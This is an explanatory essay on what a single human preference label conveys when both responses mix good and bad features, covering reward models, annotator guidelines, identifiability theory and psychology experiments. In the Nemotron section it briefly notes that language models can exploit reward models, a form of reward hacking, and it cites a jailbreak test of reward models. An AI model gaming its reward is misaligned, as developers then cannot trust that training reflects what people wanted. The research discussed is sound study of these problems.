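# What a Single Preference Label Means When Both Responses Mix Good and Bad Parts

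## How a human comparison becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Further training, based partly on human comparisons, then shapes how it answers people. In each comparison, a person called an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. This record is a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and train models to produce the kind of response that annotators chose. Each label gives only an overall verdict, although each response is usually better than the other in some ways and worse in others.

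Suppose a user asks why their bread will not rise. Response A clearly explains the most likely cause, dead yeast, but also recommends activating the yeast in water at 60 °C, which kills it. Response B contains nothing false, but it leaves out that cause and rambles. An annotator reads both and picks A.

An attribute is a quality on which the responses can differ, such as accuracy, completeness or clarity. A is more complete and clearer, but B is more accurate, so they form a mixed pair, in which each response is better than the other on at least one attribute. If B had also found the dead yeast and explained it just as clearly, it would be the dominant response, meaning at least as good as A on every attribute and better on at least one. Choosing a dominant response requires no trade-off, but the annotator of the bread pair has to trade accuracy against completeness and clarity. An attribute's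 weight is how much a difference in that attribute moves the verdict. The verdict is a whole-response label, also called a holistic label, because it covers everything in A, including the water temperature.

### From verdict to trained model

The standard pipeline took its familiar form in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair became a label unless the two responses were tied.

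The model receives the bread question as a prompt and writes two responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The annotator chooses A, and the dataset gains a row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

The developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. Its job is to predict the annotators' verdicts, and the usual link between numbers and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

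P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response would not change them. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that example answers written by contractors averaged 0. The formula also makes the substantial assumption that one score per response is enough to predict how people choose.

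Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. If the annotator chose A over B, it does this by reducing −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, which gives the annotator's choice a probability of 43%. The training step pushes A's score up and B's down, in proportion to the remaining 57%. That push would be the same whether the annotator liked A's diagnosis, liked only its clear prose, or believed that 60 °C was good advice.

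Two methods use the label to train the language model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO computes r from how much more probable a response is under the current language model than under the starting model, and trains the model on the pair to raise A's r relative to B's. Both methods rely on a row that contains nothing to separate A's diagnosis from its water temperature.

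### Which response, by how much, and because of what

The plain label on the bread pair shows which response is better, but not how much better it is or which parts made it better. It also doesn't establish that A is a good answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response need only be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

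Many projects do ask annotators for more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contains more than 40,000 labelled pairs of responses, each judged by three to five annotators. The scale ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero, so annotators could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. Each annotator also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. In principle, this covers all three questions.

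Much of this information is lost before training. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations per pair that agreed best, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. If two annotators find A slightly better and one finds B slightly better, the average is −1/3, which rounds to zero, and the team left zeros out of reward-model training. It also discarded pairs whose three best-agreeing annotations differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This is reasonable quality control, but careful annotators presumably disagree most often on mixed pairs, where the preference depends on how much weight each person gives the good and bad parts. The filter therefore probably removes hard trade-offs more often than lopsided ones.

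Training often discards the strength of a preference too. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook that almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected", whatever scale the annotators used. Anthropic, for instance, collected eight grades of preference in its early work and reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model.

Generative reward models, a newer kind that writes an analysis of the responses before scoring them, are an exception. Wang and colleagues trained one by penalising the distance between its scores and the human ones, both for the helpfulness of each response and for the strength of the preference between them, so this model does learn how strongly the annotators preferred one response. The annotators' written reasons don't appear in the training formula, and the model has to infer what might have justified the scores.

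### Instructions for mixed pairs

Annotators weigh attributes using written guidelines. Most of these guidelines are private, and the public ones handle trade-offs quite differently from one another.

The best-known rule is the one Ouyang and colleagues published for InstructGPT. For most tasks, annotators should rate a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They should prefer the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Home baking is not high-stakes, and A is arguably much more helpful, so the label depends on whether advice that kills the yeast makes A only "slightly" less truthful. Two conscientious annotators could disagree about that, and the guideline ends with an instruction to use their best judgement.

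That rule applied to the final evaluations, though people sometimes take it for the one behind InstructGPT's training. For the labels that trained the model, Ouyang and colleagues used the opposite order and had annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required design decisions, notably about when a model should refuse, that they left for later.

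The guideline that Wang and colleagues published with their 2025 dataset is among the most detailed available publicly. Under it, annotators should base the strength of their preference primarily on the overall helpfulness rating, then on correctness and completeness, treated as one attribute, and then on coherence and clarity. Length and complexity of language should normally count only when everything else is equal. Annotators should also weigh the overall impact of errors, not their number. In the guideline's example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right, because the user asked about the winner.

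The impact rule helps a little with the bread pair. The number of false statements, one in A and none in B, doesn't matter. B leaves out what the user most needed, and a user who follows A's advice will lose the next batch of yeast too. Both faults fall under correctness and completeness, so the order of priority doesn't rank one above the other, and the annotator still has to judge which does more damage. If the annotator chooses A, they must also choose between "slightly better" and "better", which the guideline bases on the gap in overall helpfulness.

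Apple's instructions seem to support the opposite verdict. *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*, from the trade publication Search Engine Land, summarises a leaked 170-page document for the company's raters. Raters score each response on six qualities, including truthfulness, concision and overall satisfaction, and then compare the two. Truthful and safe answers should always outrank misleading or harmful ones, however well written. A has a correct main answer with a wrong supporting detail, which is close to the document's definition of "partially truthful", and the rating software blocks the top satisfaction grade for any response that is not fully truthful. Read literally, the ranking rule favours B. Yet the same document reserves "much better" for cases where one response clearly fulfils the request and the other does not, and A has the stronger claim to that rating.

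Guidelines can also fail to cover pairs of middling quality. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 human judgements to evaluate, rather than train, models in ten Indian languages. Workers could choose a response with only 30–40% relevant content if the other was garbage or unrelated to the prompt. If both responses were good, they were to pick the very good one. They were to declare a tie only if necessary, for instance when both were garbage. Two responses that are each half right, like the bread pair, fit neither the instruction for good pairs nor the one for bad pairs. Workers did have to record a spoken explanation of 20 to 35 seconds, covering both why they picked the winner and why they rejected the other response, which is more than most written formats require about the losing response.

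Giving annotators the weights could avoid this vagueness. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a small study in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw two answers and a pair of equal weights, 0.7071 for helpfulness and 0.7071 for verbosity (here, how appropriate the length was), and chose the answer that better fitted that balance. The weights make the intended trade-off explicit, but a worker paid one cent per comparison must still judge how large each difference is before applying them. Nobody can tell from the choice whether the worker used the weights.

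The bread label therefore depends on the instructions as well as the responses. An annotator following InstructGPT's training priorities would probably pick A, while one strictly applying Apple's truthfulness rule would pick B. The resulting dataset rows would differ only in which response is in the "chosen" column.

### Where human comparisons enter in 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources of reward in current use: human feedback, answers that a program can check, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge scores separately and then combines into a single number. Checkable answers dominate in mathematics and coding. Lambert describes how they can also produce preference pairs without an annotator, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Human comparisons matter most where no such check exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of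 an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that such data kept its value.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. The best-documented case is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, where human labels now affect training mostly through a judge model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers trained a generative reward model on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, votes from the public comparison site Arena and synthetic safety data. They chose it over a Bradley–Terry reward model because research had found that generative reward models generalise better and are harder for the language model to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, some from human-annotated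 sets and others created by the developers. For some of the created pairs, they prompted a stronger model to give a slightly off-topic answer and paired it with a good answer from a weaker model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair of responses the language model has written to a prompt, reasoning through the strengths and weaknesses of both before scoring and ranking them.

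A judge trained on annotators' verdicts compares new pairs of responses that no person sees. If the annotators tended to forgive a wrong temperature because the diagnosis was good, the judge may well do the same, in far more comparisons than they made.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes the latest release, which still uses human data but changes how the reward is calculated. The developers trained a chat-focused model primarily with RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. The judge compared each new response with a fixed response from Gemma 4, another company's model. For the reward, the developers averaged the judge's scores on separate rubrics instead of using its single overall score.

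## What one comparison can and cannot reveal, in theory

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score. Theorists who want to know what a verdict reveals about the parts of a response usually add an assumption: the score is a weighted sum of the response's attributes. The choice then depends on the differences between the two responses, each multiplied by its weight:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)

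Here d₁ is A's lead over B on the first attribute and w₁ is that attribute's weight. The sum in brackets is the log-odds of choosing A. If it is zero, A and B are equally likely to be chosen, and a positive sum makes A more likely.

In the bread pair, A leads by one step on diagnosis, trails by one step on accuracy and leads by one step on clarity. Suppose annotators give these attributes weights of 1, 1.5 and 1. The log-odds are 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so 62% of annotators choose A. Now suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The log-odds are 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5, and again 62% choose A. The first group cares a great deal about false statements, but A's leads on diagnosis and clarity together outweigh its lower accuracy. The second group cares little about false statements. No number of votes on this pair can distinguish the groups, because every set of weights with w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0.5 gives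 the same probability of choosing A.

A single label doesn't even establish the 0.5. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 425 labels on the same pair, but preference datasets typically have one to five per pair.

A different pair separates the two groups easily. Its responses are identical except that one recommends the temperature that kills yeast. The first group picks the accurate response 82% of the time and the second group only 55%.

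### Recovering the weights from many pairs

A varied collection of pairs can reveal the weights even though one pair can't. Votes on the accuracy-only pair give the weight of accuracy, and votes on a pair that differs only in clarity give the weight of clarity. The bread pair then gives the weight of diagnosis by subtraction. Real pairs rarely differ in only one quality, but if the differences vary independently across the dataset, a standard statistical fit can work out all the weights together, even with one label per pair.

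Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give the mathematical version of this reply in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. If the true score is a weighted sum of k known features, the error in the fitted weights is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of labels, so four times as many labels roughly halve the error.

The guarantee depends on their error measure, which counts an error in a combination of weights only to the extent that the pairs in the dataset differ along that combination. If the dataset consisted of 10,000 copies of the bread pair, the fit would estimate w₁ − w₂ + w₃ very precisely, and the guarantee would cover nothing else. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes the same point about DPO, that comparisons can identify only the directions that the compared pairs span.

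This matters once developers train a language model on the fitted scores, because training pushes the model toward high-scoring responses, including kinds that were rare in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many labels the developers collect. A more cautious method that lowers the scores of responses unlike those in the dataset avoids this problem under the same assumptions.

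Their result also assumes that the features are known and fixed. In practice, the features are usually numbers inside a neural network, and training on the labels can change them as well as their weights. Someone could estimate the weights on those numbers well and still not know how much annotators care about accuracy.

### Where the pairs do not vary enough

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, borrow conditions from causal inference, the study of when an observed association reveals a cause. They treat the pair of responses like a medical treatment and the label like the patient's outcome. Labels identify differences in reward if the recorded verdict is the annotator's real verdict on that pair, if who judges a pair is unrelated to its contents, and if every combination of attributes has some chance of appearing.

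The last condition fails completely when two attributes always occur together. If every accurate response is also clear and every inaccurate one is unclear, the labels reveal only the sum of the two weights. An annotator who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about clarity would produce identical labels.

Strong correlation between attributes causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose half of all responses are accurate, half are clear, and the two attributes are unrelated. In one random pair in eight, one response is accurate but unclear and the other is clear but inaccurate. Now suppose 90% of responses have both qualities or neither, and the rest are split evenly between those that are only accurate and those that are only clear. Only one pair in 200 then has that trade-off, and the share of pairs that differ in just one of the two attributes falls from 50% to 18%. The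 weights are still recoverable in principle, but most of the labels don't help separate them. Better language models may make this worse, if their answers tend to be good in every respect or bad in every respect.

An attribute that never varies is a simpler case. If every response in a dataset is grammatical, the difference in grammar between any two responses is zero, so any weight on grammar fits the labels equally well. Real datasets contain such attributes. A reward model will still score an ungrammatical response, but the labels don't constrain that score.

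Weights can also change with the context. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can in principle learn a different rule for each task if the dataset has enough varied pairs for each one. Errors arise when the model isn't given the context or hasn't learned to use it. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 for half of the annotators and 0 for the other half. On a pair that differs only in accuracy, the first half choose the accurate response 95% of the time and the second half 50%, or 73% overall. A model that fits one weight to these choices gives accuracy a weight of about 0.98, which is far too low for the first half, too high for the second, and below the average of 1.5.

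The condition about who judges which pair fails easily when people rate answers to their own questions. In another of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model trained on those votes could learn that jargon improves answers to niche questions, even though a lay reader with the same question would disagree.

### Errors that annotators do not notice

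Annotators miss errors in practice, as the controlled studies in a later section show, but the example so far has assumed that they see every difference between the responses. With the first set of weights (1, 1.5 and 1), annotators who know that 60 °C kills yeast choose A 62% of the time. For those who don't know, the accuracy difference has no effect, so the log-odds are 2 and they choose A 88% of the time. If only 30% of annotators know, A wins about 80% of the votes (0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.88).

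On the accuracy-only pair, the same annotators pick the accurate response 60% of the time, which implies a weight of 0.39 instead of 1.5. Collecting more labels from the same people would make this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1.5. A developer would conclude that annotators care little about accuracy, when in fact most of them didn't see the problem.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds a general theory of this. A comparison can be "hard because close", meaning that the two responses really are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", meaning that one is much better but the evidence is costly to find. Both produce votes near 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in quality. Xing describes the votes with a short formula:

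ℓ = η + βΔ

Here ℓ is the log-odds of the observed choice, and Δ is the difference in value that annotators would find if they considered everything relevant. β, which is never negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. η is a default bias towards one response, for instance because of its position, format or fluency. Xing presents the formula as motivated by, but not strictly derived from, rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort.

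In the accuracy-only pair, Δ is 1.5, and the 60% split in the votes matches a β of about 0.26. Fully attentive annotators would produce the same split if Δ were a trivial 0.39.

#### How the fitted order can be wrong

If β is the same for every pair and there is no default pull, limited attention does little harm, because it shrinks all the scores by the same factor and keeps their order. It does more harm when annotators see some differences more easily than others. Xing gives an example with three responses, here called P, Q and R, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the example for one choice of numbers, with equally many votes on each pair.

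| Pair | True difference | β | Log-odds | Votes for the better response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| P against R | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| Q against R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right for every pair, but the fitted scores are about 0.98 for P, 1.11 for Q and 0 for R, which ranks Q above P, the best response. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's total wins. With 100 votes per pair, P wins 120 and Q wins 128. Q wins more in total because it beats R heavily. Its advantage over R is easy to see, while most voters miss P's larger advantage over R.

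The result also depends on which pairs the developers collected. When the log-odds are small, Xing's approximation implies that, even with the same responses and annotators, P would return to the top if the pair of Q and R appeared less than a third as often as each of the other pairs.

One test for this kind of distortion is to sum the log-odds around a loop of comparisons. If a single score for each response explains the votes, the sum must be zero, because the loop adds and subtracts each score once. Going from P to Q to R and back to P gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores can fit these votes exactly. But passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure quality. For example, a consistent bias towards familiar formats adds a fixed bonus to each response, so every loop still sums to zero.

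#### Why a better algorithm is not enough

Xing proves that even a more flexible model can't separate quality from attention using the votes alone. For any true values and attention levels, some set of default pulls will reproduce the observed votes exactly. If default pulls are ruled out, the votes can show which response is better but not by how much, because any values that agree with the majorities still fit when β can differ from pair to pair. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity.

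Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to decide which of two responses is better. If the true difference is δ, that number is at least proportional to 1/(β²δ²), even if the developer knows β and there is no default pull. With a difference of 1.5 and a permitted error rate of 5%, Xing's bound requires at least two labels when β is 1 and 144 when β is 0.1. Paying for more votes on a near-even pair may therefore be a poor use of money if the pair is hard to judge because something is hidden.

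#### The test on real votes

Xing applied the loop test to votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, treating whole models rather than single responses as the items. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes across 74 pairs of 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In votes simulated from a perfect Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced an average of 2.5%, and few simulations reached the value found in the real votes (p = 0.008).

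This is decent evidence that one score per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, though the misfit is small. It is weak evidence about attention because, as Xing notes, pooling votes from different people and prompts can create cycles even if everyone is fully attentive. The cyclic excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits the attention account, but it was absent for mathematical prompts, where one might also expect hidden errors. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06.

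### Labels made by different criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) presents a theory of pooled labels. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their mood or the criterion they were applying. The conflicting guidelines in the previous section would become hidden context if someone merged the resulting datasets without recording which guideline each label came from.

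When comparisons cover all pairs equally, a Bradley–Terry fit to preference labels provably orders responses by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives. A win counts the same whether the winner was slightly or enormously better.

Suppose annotators comparing answers to the bread question judge only clarity for 60% of labels and only accuracy for the other 40%. Besides A and B, there is now a third response, C, which is fairly clear but wrong throughout. The table gives each response's value under each criterion on a common scale, where accuracy has much higher stakes.

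| Response | Value for clarity (60% of labels) | Value for accuracy (40% of labels) | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 40% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 30% |

B has by far the highest average value, but the fitted score ranks A first because A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C.

The choice of third response can change how the fit ranks A and B. Suppose a response D rambles even more than B but contains only a small error, so its values are 0 and 5. If D replaces C, B beats D every time, while A beats D only when clarity is the criterion. B's average win rate rises to 70% and A's falls to 60%, so the fit puts B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

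Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which the fitted order matches the order of average values. Roughly, the hidden context has to act like the same kind of random noise on every response. They also show that the two orders can differ even when the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher average value, as in Xing's example. No algorithm, they show, can recover the order of average values from comparisons in all cases.

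Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can be a defect or a safeguard, depending on the case. The paper describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The gain to each of them is tiny compared with the loss to a student who needed the money. In other cases, ignoring strength is a safeguard, because averaging values would give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of influence. Averaging also requires a common scale, which the table assumed.

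The team tested the idea on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They checked how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 3.7% of the prompts, one trained only on helpfulness for 52.4%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Judging responses by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The range was wide where the two criteria conflicted, so this method gave those responses lower scores without using any information about which criterion lay behind each label.

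### What extra information restores

#### Strength of preference

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that better-or-worse labels are the wrong kind of data. In their proof, two language models differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less.

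The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one response is from how often people prefer it, so a response that 95% of people prefer counts as much better. Whitfill and Slocum object that almost everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and about as many would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, even though more is at stake in the medical case. This is a fair objection to treating the scores as measures of importance, but it doesn't affect predictions of which response wins a comparison.

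Researchers asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than giving an ordinary label. In one experiment, labellers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run on the collected data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% against 51.1%. The gap was larger when the researchers weighted pairs by the amounts people would pay (56.7% against 52.8%), and ordinary DPO did better on style. This pattern is expected because the amounts shift training towards the pairs where the choice matters most.

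Even a perfect measurement of preference strength wouldn't solve the problem of the bread pair, because the strength would be 0.5 under both sets of weights. Such a measurement could replace hundreds of repeated votes, but it wouldn't show whether the annotator had forgiven a serious error or ignored a trivial one.

#### Grades and ties

Graded labels such as "slightly better" are a cheaper way to measure the strength of a preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, and training the reward model to predict 0.75 instead of 1. They prove that finer grades reduce the risk of overfitting, as long as the grades are right on average.

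In their experiments, a small Llama model trained on plain labels reached 76.7% accuracy on an unfamiliar test set. With three grades it reached 80.2%, and with five 81.0%. On data like the training set, the gain was less than half a percentage point. A stronger reward model generated all the labels, so by design the grades met the condition of being right on average. Grades from human annotators, who may use "slightly" in different ways, could well help less.

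Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Including some ties helped on familiar data but made no consistent difference on the unfamiliar test set. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

How much we can learn about the weights from a tie depends on the pair. A tie between two nearly identical responses is uninformative. A tie on the bread pair would mean that accuracy weighs about as much as diagnosis and clarity combined, provided the annotators noticed the error. Many developers discard ties and lose some of their best evidence about how people trade one attribute against another.

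#### Other additions to the record

Two recent papers identify what else developers could record. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that estimate both a response's average score and how widely opinions of it vary. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale. Adding information about how likely each response is to clear two fixed levels of quality does determine it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that known margins of preference strength can also determine the scale if they don't sum to zero around a loop of comparisons. The reward differences cancel around the loop, and what is left depends on the scale.

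*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking for the best of three responses can reveal which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose half of annotators prefer A to B, and A′ is a near-copy of A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if the three responses were unrelated and equally liked. When people choose the best of all three, B gets half the votes if A′ is a near-copy of A, but a third if the responses are unrelated.

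Response times may help to distinguish close pairs from hidden differences. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. The choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is uncertain whether this also holds when people compare two long answers. An annotator who never suspects that 60 °C is wrong will probably decide quickly.

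#### Stated reasons

Asking people why they chose one option gives direct information about how they weigh its features. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms was better, which was better on each feature, and which features had mattered. They assumed that any feature a person didn't mention was irrelevant to the choice. This let them create extra training pairs by swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the label.

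The method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward, especially when only one of six features mattered. In a study with 36 participants, people who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than people who gave plain labels, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The participants also knew exactly why one mushroom was better, because the researchers had given them a scoring rule to apply.

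Assuming that unmentioned features are irrelevant is risky for mixed pairs. An annotator who writes that A "finds the cause" may have counted the wrong temperature against it and chosen A anyway. Treating accuracy as irrelevant would then wrongly set its weight to zero. Swapping features is also much harder in text than in a list of mushroom traits, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, replaced the list of features with reasons written as ordinary sentences. Their experiments are in simulated robotics, not language, and a program generated both the labels and the reasons. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours.

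A reward model trained on this task with labels alone was 98% accurate before the swap and 54% after it. Training on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised accuracy after the swap only to 60%. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 82%. The method converts the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation of the robot's movements, and requires the part of the representation along that direction to explain the preference. How the reason is used in training matters a lot, since training the model to predict the reason as well as the label gave only 62%.

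Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs was enough to reach 78%. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task helped the models without reasons only marginally, as the theory predicts when two attributes rarely vary separately. Reasons did not always help, however. With four training tasks, the model with reasons was slightly worse than the one without them at pulling the larger cube (86% against 91%).

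Another of their experiments is closer to the bread pair. A program scored each robot movement by a weighted sum of components, such as keeping a firm grip and avoiding collisions, and chose the movement with the higher total. It then gave one component as the reason, usually one on which the winner had a large lead. On a task that the reward model hadn't trained on, its accuracy rose from 55% without reasons to 66% with them. The program had access to its own weights and always gave a reason consistent with them, but it seldom mentioned a component on which the winner had done worse. For the bread pair, such a reason would be A's diagnosis, and it wouldn't show how much the wrong temperature had counted against A.

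## How people combine good and bad features: experiments from psychology

The weighted sum is a convenient assumption about how people choose, and psychologists have tested it against simpler rules since the 1960s. Their participants mostly judged gambles, consumer goods or other people, usually with only a few attributes, whereas an annotator first has to find the attributes in a long text. The experiments therefore show which processes could produce a preference label, but are weaker evidence about which one does.

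### Adding

The best-known defence of adding comes from research on prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) presented evidence that even improper linear models predict better than experts' intuition. A proper linear model weights its variables to best predict some outcome, such as a graduate student's grades. An improper one sets the weights more crudely, for instance by making them all equal.

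One example retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) predicts a couple's happiness from whether they have sex more often than they argue. Of 30 happy couples, 28 did, and none of 12 unhappy couples did.

These results show that adding is a good way to judge, but they don't show that people judge this way. If experts are less accurate than a crude sum, they probably weren't adding consistently. With equal weights, the sum for the bread pair is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so A is the better response.

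### Averaging

Someone who judges an option by averaging the values of its features can think less of it after learning something good about it. If one feature is rated 8 and another is rated 4, the ratings add up to 12, but their average is 6, which is lower than the first rating alone. This averaging rule is associated with the psychologist Norman Anderson, who studied how people form an impression of a stranger from a list of adjectives.

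*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reports seven studies in which presenters included every favourable detail, while evaluators averaged the details. In the first study, presenters chose to spend more money to make a bundle of products look more expensive, which made evaluators value it less. *Top 10 reasons* extends the finding to persuasive messages, which are closer to a chatbot's answer. Adding mildly convincing reasons to strong ones made a message less persuasive.

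The same thing can happen when the extra parts include bad ones. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. This happened only when people judged each set on its own; when they saw the sets side by side, they preferred the larger one. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found the same pattern in four further studies, with people averaging the parts when they evaluate one package alone and adding them when they compare two.

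Preference labels come from comparisons, so this evidence favours adding over averaging. Averaging could still matter where raters score each response before comparing them, as Apple's raters do.

Like the larger dinner set, Response A offers more, but part of it is bad. The analogy is imperfect because the owner can throw away a broken plate, while a user who follows the wrong temperature kills the yeast.

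### Elimination

In elimination by aspects, a rule that Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, people pick one desirable feature, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat with another feature until one option is left. They don't trade attributes against each other. *Elimination by aspects*, an online reference entry, gives the example of a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, and then those with poor reviews.

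With only two options, the first feature that one has and the other lacks decides the choice. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula from an earlier model by Frank Restle:

P(A preferred to B) = v(only A) / (v(only A) + v(only B))

Here v(only A) is the total importance of the features that A has and B lacks. If diagnosis and clarity each have an importance of 1 and accuracy has 1.5, A wins 2/3.5 = 57% of the time. The weighted sum gave 62% with the same numbers. A hundred votes on the pair would not reliably separate these predictions, because the standard error is about five percentage points. But under elimination, each annotator decides on a single attribute, without judging whether A's diagnosis makes up for its error.

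The table applies each rule to the bread pair. For the rows about points, suppose the annotator gives A 7 points for its diagnosis and −4 for its wrong temperature, and gives B 2 points for a sound but minor tip, the only feature they find in it.

| Rule | Calculation or deciding feature | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding of attributes | 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 in A's favour | A |
| Adding up points | A: 7 − 4 = 3; B: 2 | A |
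| Averaging points | A: 3/2 = 1.5; B: 2/1 = 2 | B |
| Elimination, starting with accuracy | Only B contains nothing false | B |
| Elimination, starting with diagnosis | Only A finds the cause | A |

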